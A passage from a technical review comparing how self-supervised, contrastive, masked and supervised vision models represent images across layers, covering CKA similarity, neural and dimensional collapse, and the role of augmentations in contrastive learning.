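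Park and colleagues also took the Fourier transform of the representations across the patch grid. SimMIM's representations contained more high-frequency variation, such as fine texture, while MoCo v3's were dominated by slow changes across the image, such as the shape of a large object. Two tests with linear probes were consistent with this. On images whose textures had been replaced by style transfer, MoCo v3 depended more on shape than SimMIM or even a supervised ViT did. High-frequency noise reduced SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo v3's.

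*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) reports that MAE, a masked model, did much better than DINOv2 on a test of sensitivity to the global structure of an image, so it is too simple to say that contrastive models represent the whole and masked models the parts. DINOv2 combines a loss like DINO's with masked prediction, which makes its low score hard to attribute to either. A model can also depend on texture for classification and still represent the layout.

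The strongest evidence that the objectives act at different depths comes from combining them. Park and colleagues trained a ViT on a weighted sum of the contrastive and masked-image-modelling losses, with 20% of the weight on the contrastive loss. The early layers behaved like those of SimMIM, a masked-image model, with attention that depended on the patch and more high-frequency variation, while the late layers behaved like those of MoCo v3, a contrastive model. Hybrid models could also outperform models trained on either loss alone, both in linear probing and after fine-tuning (further training on labelled data).

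### Masked models and the missing shared middle

In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) computed CKA between all layers of MoCo v3, DINO and MAE, each a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. MoCo v3 and DINO were very similar at matching depths until the last three of their 12 blocks. MAE was much less similar to either, and the difference began early and was largest in the attention and normalisation layers.

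The networks had some structure in common, but at different depths. The first quarter of MAE's layers resembled the first half of the other two networks, and the remaining three quarters resembled their second half. MAE's nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet began to fall behind MoCo v3's after the third block.

Walmer and colleagues found more agreement at the last layer. MAE's class token was as similar to DINO's and MoCo v3's as to BEiT's, although MAE's loss never applies to the class token directly. The patch tokens of MAE, DINO and MoCo v3 were also highly similar, while CLIP's and the supervised model's had little in common with each other.

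The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because similarity in each is relative to the other pairs measured. Shekhar and colleagues found a very close match between MoCo v3 and DINO, and MAE looks distant by comparison. Walmer and colleagues also measured CLIP and a supervised model, whose patch tokens are so dissimilar that those of MAE and DINO look close. The loss in CLIP and the supervised model applies only to the class token, which leaves the final patch tokens loosely constrained. Patch tokens can even serve other purposes. *RADIO1D* (2026) finds that three patches of SigLIP 2, at the same positions in every image, act as summaries of the whole image, whereas DINOv3's patch features vary smoothly with the image's content.

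Masked models can also depart from the summary by losing linear-probe accuracy in their last layers. Park and colleagues probed every layer and found SimMIM more accurate than MoCo v3 in the early layers but less accurate in the later ones, with its accuracy falling towards the output. They suggest that SimMIM's prediction head is too light to rebuild an image, so the last few encoder layers do some of the decoding. MAE has a separate decoder, and its late encoder layers, except the very last, do not lose high-frequency information as SimMIM's do.

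Comparisons within single networks support this explanation. Walmer and colleagues found that BEiT's late layers resembled its early layers more than its middle ones, as if the network were returning to local detail. The base-size MAE did not show this pattern, but the two larger ones did, despite their separate decoder. Nearest-neighbour accuracy peaked at the last of 12 layers in the base MAE, at layer 20 of 24 in the large one and at layer 23 of 32 in the largest.

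Some of the divergence in late layers has causes other than the objective. *ViT-Split* (2025) reports that early layers are more similar than late ones even between DINOv2 models of different sizes. A comparison between objectives therefore needs a baseline for each layer, because the same CKA score may be low for an early layer and ordinary for a late one.

### How much the differences matter for a task

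Walmer and colleagues tested every layer of the six ViT-B/16 models without fine-tuning them. The tests were classifying ImageNet images by nearest neighbour, retrieving photographs of the same landmark, tracking object outlines through a video, and finding the same point on two objects of the same kind. The table gives each model's best score on each test, with the layer that produced it (out of 12) in parentheses. Higher scores are better.

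| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Landmark retrieval | Video segmentation | Matching points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.8 (12) | 0.45 (12) | 0.59 (8) | 28.6 (9) |
| CLIP | 75.8 (12) | 0.40 (12) | 0.60 (9) | 30.7 (8) |
| DINO | 76.1 (12) | 0.37 (12) | 0.60 (12) | 28.3 (9) |
| MoCo v3 | 71.6 (12) | 0.31 (12) | 0.61 (11) | 25.9 (9) |
| MAE | 45.2 (12) | 0.15 (10) | 0.54 (12) | 22.7 (11) |
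| BEiT | 26.8 (8) | 0.14 (8) | 0.58 (9) | 24.1 (8) |

The models are 57 points apart on ImageNet but much closer on the two tasks that depend on individual patches. The supervised model has an advantage on ImageNet, since it trained on the labels used in the test.

Nearest-neighbour accuracy also understates the class information in MAE, because it depends on images of the same class lying close together. Shekhar and colleagues found that a linear probe on the last layer's class token reached 67.7% for MAE and 77.8% for DINO. Giving the probe the class tokens from all layers raised MAE to 70.1% and lowered DINO to 77.2%, which still left MAE about 7 points behind. So some of MAE's class information is spread across its layers, while nearly all of DINO's is available in the last one.

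The order can reverse on a task that requires locating objects. Using frozen encoders for object detection, Shekhar and colleagues measured an average precision of 30.3 for MAE and 28.8 for MoCo v3. MAE's advantage was on small objects (18.7 against 15.5), and it was slightly behind on large ones. DINO scored higher than MAE but fell to 30.0 when they retrained it without its small extra crops.

Fine-tuning removes much of the difference. When Shekhar and colleagues fine-tuned MAE on ImageNet labels, its representations became highly similar to those of a MoCo v3 model trained without labels. The attention and normalisation layers, previously the least similar, became the most similar. Adding features from earlier layers no longer improved a probe's performance, because fine-tuning had moved the class information to the end of the network. The final class token also no longer encoded which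 way an object faced. Two encoders with similar accuracy after fine-tuning may therefore have had quite different representations before it.

### Better features below the output

As the table shows, CLIP's best layer for matching points is layer 8 of 12. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect of this kind in a CLIP-style model with 1.9 billion parameters. Its intermediate layers matched or nearly matched those of AIMv2, a model trained to generate captions, at answering questions about images, and those of DINOv2 at locating things. Caption generation is usually expected to give the best features for the first kind of task, and self-supervision the best for the second.

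Most of this was lost by the last layer. The other two models also got worse towards the last layer on tasks far from their own objectives, DINOv2 on questions about images and AIMv2 on detection and tracking. Bolya and colleagues suggest that the last layers of a contrastive model act as a decoder for its loss, assembling the single vector that the loss compares with the caption. About six layers did this in their 24-layer model. Comparing only final layers would therefore exaggerate how much the objective limits what a network learns.

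The profile across layers also depended on the training recipe. Changes such as raising the image resolution in stages and using stronger augmentation improved the best layer's detection score by almost 10 points over standard CLIP. The last layer stopped improving after the first change, the staged resolution. Changing how the network pools its patches into one vector moved the best layer deeper. All these versions used the contrastive image-caption loss, so a difference between two published encoders at a given layer may come from the training recipe rather than the loss.

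Some vision networks lose information about printed words in their later layers. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested supervised ViTs, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 at every layer. All of them had text-related information in earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3 kept it to the last layer. DINOv2 and DINOv3 belong to the same family of objectives, although DINOv3 adds a loss term that stabilises patch features, so the family alone does not determine which information a network keeps.

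Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, control for more alternative explanations by comparing CLIP, DINO and MAE models of about a billion parameters trained on the same web data. They trained a classifier on photographs and tested it on images of the printed class names, then did the reverse. In DINO and MAE, recognition within each kind of image was good by 60 to 70% of the network's depth, but transfer between photographs and printed names stayed near chance throughout. In CLIP, transfer appeared only in the last tenth of the network, after recognition of both kinds of image had developed. This difference in the last layers can be attributed to the training objective, at least at this size, though a DINO model with 7 billion parameters and more training data did show some transfer.

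### Recent encoders compared with one another

CKA is symmetric, so it cannot tell whether one late layer contains what another lacks. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, use a directional score called information imbalance. For each image $i$ out of $N$, one finds the nearest neighbour in representation $A$ and looks up that neighbour's rank $r_i$ by distance in representation $B$. The score is

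$$\Delta(A \to B) \approx \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i.$$

It is near 0 when neighbours in $A$ are also neighbours in $B$, and near 1 when they are unrelated.

One study compared DINOv2, a supervised ViT, the supervised convolutional network ConvNeXt, and iGPT, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. For every model except iGPT, layers at similar relative depths were the most alike. A late layer of DINOv2 predicted neighbours in the ViT with an imbalance of at most 0.4, compared with about 0.6 in the other direction. Lower imbalance means better prediction, so DINOv2's late representation appears to contain more information.

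Part of the extra information is low-level. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours were in the same category of edge density, colour warmth or texture as the image, against about 15% by chance. That share fell considerably in the late layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. iGPT grouped images by meaning in its middle layers, then lost this grouping towards the output. This resembles the return to local detail in BEiT and the larger MAEs, and may have the same cause, since iGPT also has to produce pixels. However, DINOv2 had nearly four times as many parameters as the ViT and different training data, so the objective may not account for all of its advantage.

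*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared eight encoders on 8,000 images of hands, using each model's best layer for predicting physical measurements. Its results are harder to reconcile with a simple grouping by objective. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a CKA of 0.88, as one would expect. But SigLIP, which trains on captions, was more similar to DINOv2 (0.70) than to CLIP (0.52) or to its successor, SigLIP 2 (0.53). Similarity was also almost unrelated to performance, with a rank correlation of 0.03 between CKA and the gap in probe accuracy across all 28 pairs. CLIP and SigLIP 2 were the least similar pair, at 0.41, yet they were equally accurate.

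Shekhar and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what makes networks similar. They found that a ViT and a convolutional network trained with related self-supervised objectives were more alike than two ViTs trained with different ones. Their three main ViTs were all trained on ImageNet, whereas the recent encoders also differ in data, training recipe and additional loss terms. Networks may therefore group by objective, but too weakly for the grouping to show when those other factors vary.

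## Two kinds of collapse: one point per class, and too few dimensions

If a classifier trains for long enough, its last layers can lose information by mapping all the training images of one class to almost the same vector, while the vectors for different classes spread out evenly. Researchers call this *neural collapse*. Networks trained without labels can also lose information, because their representations may vary along only a few of the available dimensions. This is *dimensional collapse*, and it can occur with or without neural collapse.

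### One point per class

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers well past the point where they stopped making errors on their training images. The networks covered three architectures and seven datasets. As training continued, four things happened in the layer just before the output:

- The variation within each class shrank towards zero, so each image's vector approached its class mean.
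- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles, with the angles as wide as possible.
- The classifier's weight vectors became proportional to these centred class means.
- The classifier came to choose the class whose mean was nearest to the image's vector.

The angle follows from the fact that the centred means of equally large classes sum to zero. If $C$ unit vectors all have cosine $a$ with one another, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)a$. Setting this to zero gives

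$$a = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

Two classes therefore point in opposite directions, and three form an equilateral triangle. With ten classes, the cosine between any two is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees. With 1,000 classes, any two are almost perpendicular. Arranging $C$ classes this way takes $C-1$ dimensions. Network A in the earlier example, which stores 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, is a fully collapsed classifier with two classes.

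Cross-entropy leads there because it keeps falling after every answer is right. With ten classes, the loss is 0.059 if the correct class's score is 5 above each of the others, and 0.0004 if it is 10 above. Larger features and weights would widen this margin, but training usually includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so the best solution is the one with the widest margin for a given size.

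A simplified model shows why variation within a class does not help reduce the loss. Suppose the optimiser can place each image's vector anywhere, with a penalty that grows with the vector's squared length. For fixed classifier weights, cross-entropy is a convex function of the vector. Replacing all the vectors of one class with their mean therefore never raises the average loss, and it lowers the average squared length unless the vectors were already equal. The average cosine between pairs of $C$ unit vectors cannot be lower than $-1/(C-1)$, so the even arrangement spreads the classes as widely as possible. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that, in certain cases of this type of model, every global minimum of cross-entropy with weight decay shows neural collapse.

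At full collapse, the last layer no longer contains information about a dog's pose, its background or anything else that varies within its class. It also loses the similarities between classes, because one breed of dog is as far from another breed as from a lorry. Any two fully collapsed classifiers with the same classes have a CKA of 1 on their training images, since their class means differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. The last layers of two classifiers may therefore be highly similar because of the labels alone.

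All this concerns the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse can fail to appear on test images, and that in several settings more collapse on the training images was associated with worse test performance. Papyan and colleagues found that training beyond zero error raised test accuracy by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but on ImageNet it lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 64.5% for the ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet, another architecture.

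### Whether collapse helps with new classes

If neural collapse removes information, a collapsed representation should be less useful for other tasks. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested this with nine classification losses, training eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each. They measured class separation as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

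where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all images. Full collapse gives 1. The table shows five of the losses. The Food and Cars columns give the accuracy of a linear probe on photographs of dishes and of car models, and the last column gives the average accuracy on eight datasets after fine-tuning the whole network.

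| Loss | Class separation | ImageNet (%) | Food (%) | Cars (%) | Fine-tuned average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.35 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 0.43 | 77.9 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 86.3 |
| Logit penalty | 0.60 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.64 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 0.85 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 85.6 |

Of the nine losses, ordinary softmax cross-entropy had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the best features for most other datasets. Across all nine, the rank correlation between class separation and probe accuracy on other datasets was −0.93.

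The losses differ in other ways too, so Kornblith and colleagues varied the temperature within one of them, cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77 while ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6%. The features became much less useful for identifying car models, where accuracy fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

More separated representations did give better results when the classes stayed the same and a new linear classifier relearned the ImageNet classes from 40,000 images. A pets dataset, in which 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, was a partial exception to the general pattern. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between losses. Measured by CKA, the networks differed consistently only from about the thirteenth of their 16 blocks onwards, and fine-tuning changes these late layers substantially.

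Galanti and colleagues argue that collapse can help with new classes. For two classes with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, they measure it by

$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_1 + \mathrm{Var}_2}{2\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2},$$

which is 0 at full collapse. They assume that the training classes and the new classes come at random from the same pool. If $V$ is low on the training classes, it should then also be low on the new ones, with an error term that shrinks as the number of training classes grows. Tight clusters are easy to learn from a few examples. For $k$ new classes with $n$ examples each, a classifier that picks the nearest class mean has an expected error of at most $16(k-1)V(1+1/n)$.

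This guarantee is loose. With $V = 0.01$ and five examples of each of five classes, it only guarantees an error of at most 0.77, while random guessing would give 0.80. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, also notes that the bound on transfer error can be very large even when the actual error is small.

Galanti and colleagues' experiments are more informative, and they conflict less with the nine-loss comparison than the theory might suggest. They trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes. Networks with more training classes collapsed less on those classes but more on new ones, and they learned the new classes better from five examples each. So here too, stronger collapse on the training classes went with worse transfer, although the number of classes changed at the same time. Transfer benefited instead from tight clustering of the new classes. Networks may cluster new classes tightly when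 these resemble the training classes in kind, as the theory assumes. Distinguishing car models is different because it depends on details that ImageNet training treats as variation within a class.

### Too few dimensions

Self-supervised training has no classes to collapse to, but it can still produce representations with little variation. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, distinguish complete collapse, where every input gets the same vector, from dimensional collapse, where the vectors differ but stay within a lower-dimensional subspace. They found dimensional collapse in contrastive learning despite its use of negatives. After they trained SimCLR on ImageNet, the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional outputs showed close to zero variance along a number of directions.

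The covariance of a representation is the sum of the covariance between class means and the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_T = \Sigma_B + \Sigma_W$. In neural collapse, $\Sigma_W$ goes to zero while $\Sigma_B$ keeps $C-1$ equal nonzero eigenvalues, where $C$ is the number of classes. In dimensional collapse, $\Sigma_T$ has eigenvalues near zero, whatever the classes are. After full neural collapse, an ImageNet classifier with 2,048 dimensions would still vary equally along 999 of them, while one with ten classes would use only nine. A self-supervised network could also be limited to nine dimensions but use them for pose and colour, and so keep images of the same class apart.

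Few variances are exactly zero, so researchers need a graded count of dimensions. One is the participation ratio of the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the covariance matrix,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

Eigenvalues of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 4, and (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) give $1.69/1.03 \approx 1.64$. *RankMe* (2022) uses a different score, the exponential of an entropy:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

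Here $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the output matrix. For centred outputs, they are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The second example then scores 3.41, because the square root gives weak directions more weight. An effective dimension can therefore be interpreted only if its formula is given.

*RankMe* reports that this score, computed on the training images without labels, predicts how well a network's representations will perform on other datasets. Researchers can therefore use it to choose training settings without labelled data. The score uses the outputs after the projection head, but it is also a guide to the representation before the head, because performance at the two points rises and falls almost together. However, the score counts directions regardless of what they encode. Pure random noise would score close to the maximum, so a high score does not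 guarantee that a representation is useful.

### What causes dimensional collapse

Jing and colleagues identify two causes, which they analyse in linear networks. One is augmentation that changes an image more than images differ from one another. For a single layer $z = Wx$ trained with InfoNCE, the weights follow

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \Sigma_{\text{data}} - \Sigma_{\text{aug}},$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between images and $\Sigma_{\text{aug}}$ is a weighted covariance of the changes made by augmentation. Suppose that along some direction these variances are 1 and 2. $X$ is then −1 in that direction, and the weights shrink as $e^{-t}$. Such a direction is of no use for matching two copies of a photograph, since the copies differ more along it than unrelated photographs do. The proof treats $X$ as fixed, although it changes during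 real training.

The other cause is depth, which operates even when augmentation is weak. Gradient descent on a network with several layers tends towards solutions with few dimensions, even though no term in the loss favours them. This effect is known as implicit regularisation. In a two-layer network $z = W_2W_1x$, the singular values of the two matrices become paired. If both values in a pair equal $\sigma$, each grows at a rate of $v\sigma^3$, where $v$ is the value of $X$ in that direction. For equal $v$, a pair at 0.5 grows 125 times as fast as a pair at 0.1, so the weaker direction falls further behind. With a single layer, the rate would be $v\sigma$, and the ratio between the stronger and weaker singular values would stay the same.

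### How training objectives resist it

Negatives rule out a constant output, but the outputs for a batch of images can be well separated in far fewer than 128 dimensions. VICReg's variance and covariance terms act on the dimensions directly. The covariance term penalises dimensions that copy each other, which the variance term alone would not prevent. Two identical dimensions could each have a variance of 1, but the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix would be 2 and 0.

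Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, go further and specify the whole distribution of outputs. Their target is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same variance in every direction. At each training step, a term called SIGReg projects the outputs onto random directions and penalises any difference between the projected values and a standard Gaussian. The full loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg},$$

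where $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures how well the representations of different views of an image agree. This is stricter than a condition on the covariance. Points arranged in the shape of an X can have uncorrelated coordinates, each with a perfect Gaussian distribution, but a projection along one of the diagonals reveals the shape.

The argument for this target assumes that nobody knows which tasks the representation will serve. The weights of a linear probe fitted to noisy labels have variance proportional to $\sum_k 1/\lambda_k$. For a fixed total variance of the representation, this sum is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Eigenvalues of (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), rescaled to the same total as (1, 1, 1, 1), make the variance of the weights about 2.5 times as high. The preference for a Gaussian comes from a similar analysis of nearest-neighbour and kernel predictors. If something is known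 about the task, a representation that gives more variance to the relevant directions could be better.

In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) find that SIGReg does not achieve an isotropic Gaussian in practice, and they dispute that it should. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but LeJEPA's agreement term links the two. They propose a term that constrains lengths and directions separately without requiring independence, and report that it matches LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes over the data. Their objection concerns the exact shape of the distribution and does not imply that LeJEPA's features have too few dimensions.

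The projection head is a simpler protection for contrastive networks. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR with and without one, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Without a head, dimensional collapse reached the encoder's 2,048-dimensional representation, and a linear probe scored 51.5%. A linear head raised this to 61.1% and a nonlinear one to 66.5%. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) shows varying degrees of collapse after the head and none before it for several methods.

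In the linear case, the head appears to help because it takes on the low rank that the encoder would otherwise acquire. Jing and colleagues replaced the trained linear head with a fixed low-rank one, and accuracy rose slightly, to 62.3%. They then removed the head and applied the loss to only some of the encoder's output dimensions, which gave 62.7%. The remaining dimensions still received useful information through the residual connections. Their theory does not explain why a nonlinear head works better than any of these.

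### Collapse in larger models

Even ImageNet classifiers don't usually reach full neural collapse. The softmax networks of Kornblith and colleagues had a class separation of 0.35 on their training images, far from 1, and it peaked early in training before falling. Papyan and colleagues, by contrast, used no augmentation and trained until their networks made almost no errors on the training images.

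Self-supervised methods still need protection against collapse. Balestriero and LeCun say the leading methods of 2025 depend on a delicate combination of safeguards, and report training a 1.8-billion-parameter ViT stably with SIGReg instead. A stable loss does not measure how many dimensions the network uses, so it is still unclear how much dimensional collapse affects the largest encoders.

Next-token prediction is also classification, but neural collapse is difficult to reach. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained 230 causal language models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on simple children's stories. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, and the models had at most 1,024 dimensions, too few for the evenly spaced arrangement. The same context can also precede different tokens. A comma follows "Once upon a time" in only about three-quarters of cases, and one context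 vector cannot lie at the means of several tokens at once.

The models nevertheless moved some way towards collapse as they grew and trained for longer. Contexts with the same next token became more tightly clustered, and the token means spread more evenly over a sphere. The models' predictions also agreed more often with the nearest token mean, but the token means did not align with the output weights the way class means do in image classifiers.

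Wu and Papyan also trained 21 copies of a small two-layer model, changing only the order of the training data. Across the copies, evenness of the means and agreement with the nearest mean each accounted for about 49% of the variation in validation loss, and tightness of the clusters accounted for 19%. These are correlations, and Wu and Papyan leave open whether they hold in models orders of magnitude larger.

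The convexity argument for image classifiers suggests that a language model might instead collapse contexts with the same probabilities for every possible next token to a single final vector. Keeping their vectors apart would not lower the loss, even if the texts mean different things. Contexts that precede the same token in the training text usually still differ in those probabilities, so the model needs different vectors to predict them correctly.

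## How augmentations decide what a contrastive model keeps

When a loss matches two views of an image, the augmentations largely determine which information the network loses, because they define which inputs the loss treats as the same. Negatives, variance terms and projection heads stop the network from losing too much information, but they do not determine what it loses.

### Invariance

An encoder $f$ is *invariant* to a transformation $t$ if $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ for every input $x$. Trained networks are invariant only to a degree, which researchers can measure as the average similarity between a network's representations of augmented copies of the same image.

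A loss that matches two views rewards invariance to whatever the augmentation changes. Suppose that photographs vary in shape $c$ and colour $s$, which are independent and have variance 1, and that a network outputs one number, $z = ac + bs$. The augmentation keeps the shape and draws a new colour $s'$ at random. The outputs for the two views then differ by $b(s - s')$, and their average squared distance is $2b^2$. If the output's variance is fixed at $a^2 + b^2 = 1$ to prevent collapse, this distance is smallest when $b = 0$ and the output depends only on shape. A contrastive loss has the same effect, because the colour of one view doesn't help identify the other.

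Invariance to an augmentation can hurt tasks that depend on what the augmentation changes. For example, two species of flower might differ only in colour, one red and one blue. If training shifts colours at random around the whole colour wheel, views of the red flower look just like views of the blue one. A fully invariant encoder gives both the same vector, and no classifier trained on that vector can do better than guessing. If the shifts covered only a tenth of the wheel, red would never turn into blue, and the encoder could lower its loss by telling the two apart.

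In practice the encoder usually keeps more than this suggests, because the projection head can discard information that the loss penalises, as it did with rotation in SimCLR. But the head does not always remove everything. Although SimCLR's training included removing colour, in 2020 Chen and colleagues could still tell colour images from greyscale ones 97.4% of the time from the head's output, where guessing gives 80%. A probe for the two flowers might also do better than guessing, though identifying a hue is harder than detecting greyscale.

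### The content and style theorem

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a general version of this argument. They call the factors that augmentation never changes *content*, $c$, and those that it may change *style*, $s$. The theorem has four premises:

1. Each image is $x = f(c, s)$, where $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the image determines every factor.
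2. The factors are continuous, and practically every combination of values can occur.
3. An augmented image is $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$, with exactly the same content.
4. Every style factor has some chance of changing, alone or with others, and the factors that change can move to any nearby combination of values.

Content and style do not have to be independent. Content may even cause style, as when a flower's species affects its colour.

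Let $g$ be a smooth encoder whose output has as many dimensions as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1. The theorem concerns encoders that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they are spread evenly. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this kind as the number of negatives grows. The theorem's conclusion is that $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, so the representation contains all the information about content and nothing else.

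The proof starts from the fact that some function of content alone makes the first term zero and spreads the outputs evenly, so any other minimiser must do both too. If its output depended on a style factor, then by premise 4 some augmentation would change the output, and the first term would be above zero. The even spread also requires the encoder to keep all of the content, because giving different contents the same output would leave part of the output space empty or crowded.

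The augmentation alone determines what counts as content, whether or not people find it meaningful. With full colour shifts, the colour of the two flowers is style. But a probe can still predict a style factor that the network has discarded if that factor depends on content. On artificial data with five content and five style factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues recovered almost all the variation in content and 7% of the variation in style when the two were independent. When style depended on content, they recovered 80% of the variation in style.

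Real crops are unlikely to satisfy premise 4. A crop that moves the object also enlarges it and removes part of the background, so several factors change together in a fixed way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that image augmentations tend to change factors together like this, and that they can also produce images outside the range of $f$. Crops can also violate premise 3, because they may miss the object. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that no inverse transformation can recover the discarded region.

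Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the effect of these violations on rendered images of seven kinds of object, such as teapots and horses, using a ResNet-18 trained with InfoNCE. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy at predicting class (chance is 0.14) and the share of variation in four other factors that they could predict from the representation.

| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
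|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Colour distortion removed hue and crops removed position, as expected from the theorem. Class should also have been content in every row, but it was reliably readable only when training combined crops with colour distortion. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed hue or position in the renderer instead of altering the finished image, class was readable every time. They describe class as the only content left when both augmentations are used, but the spotlight's position was also highly predictable (0.93 with small crops).

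### When one feature hides another

Of the features in the table, the network trained on small crops kept only the background colour. Colour can also be a shortcut in photographs. In their 2020 experiments, Chen and colleagues cropped every image, then applied another augmentation to one of the two copies. No single augmentation gave good representations, even though the network could match the copies almost perfectly. The best pair was cropping with colour distortion. Chen and colleagues suspect that cropping alone lets the network match copies by colour, because colour histograms are usually similar across crops of one photograph but differ between photographs.

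Adding colour distortion to cropping raised SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 43.6% to 65.4% in *Augmentations vs Algorithms* (Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues, 2024). A classifier needs colour distortion less, because colour alone rarely identifies the class. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an augmentation policy designed for supervised learning gave the best supervised result (77.1%), but SimCLR did 3.4 points worse with that policy than with SimCLR's default.

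Here the augmentation preserves both colour and shape, but the network learns only one of them. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) calls this *feature suppression* and describes it as an open problem that existing augmentations cannot always solve. Its evidence comes mostly from methods with explicit negatives, such as SimCLR, and from artificial images that combine competing features. Picking out one photograph from a batch of 4,096 takes 12 bits of information. Once colour supplies those bits, learning shape would reduce the loss very little, which may be why suppression happens.

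*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that, for any feature in its model, an encoder that suppresses the feature and one that distinguishes its values can both reach the minimum InfoNCE loss. Lowering the loss further therefore need not prevent suppression. This result is compatible with the content and style theorem, under which the best encoder keeps all the content, because the two allow different encoders. The 2021 proof permits any measurable function, which can spread a few features evenly over the whole output space. Von Kügelgen and colleagues require a smooth function with one output dimension per content factor, which has to use every factor to fill the space. They also found that an encoder with fewer dimensions learns only a mixture of the content, while one with more uses the extra dimensions for style.

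### How much two views should share

Cropping without colour distortion leaves the two views with too much in common, and shifting the colours of the two flowers leaves them with too little. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, describe this balance using mutual information $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another. For an image $x$, a label $y$ and views $v_1$ and $v_2$, they propose choosing the views that minimise

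$$I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y).$$

The views should share everything relevant to the task and nothing else. If two equally common flower species differ only in colour, the label carries one bit of information, and views with randomised colours share none of it. The best views therefore depend on the task. This proposal assumes that the encoder keeps exactly the information the views share. Feature suppression shows that this is not always true.

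Tian and colleagues varied the shared information by training on pairs of 64-pixel patches from the same photograph and increasing the horizontal and vertical offset between them from 64 to 384 pixels. Accuracy on two sets of small images rose, peaked at 128 pixels, and then fell. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) found a similar curve for other augmentations. But when Tian and colleagues split images into colour channels and used these as the views, accuracy kept rising as the shared information fell, so that experiment did not reach the point where views share too little.

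The same limit on useful augmentation appears outside contrastive learning. *Self-Supervised Visual On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model to answer questions about an augmented image, with guidance from a teacher that receives the original. Accuracy fell from 71.5% with mild crops to 68.8% with moderate crops and 67.4% with strong ones, probably because the crops removed information the student needed to answer.

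### Keeping separate invariances

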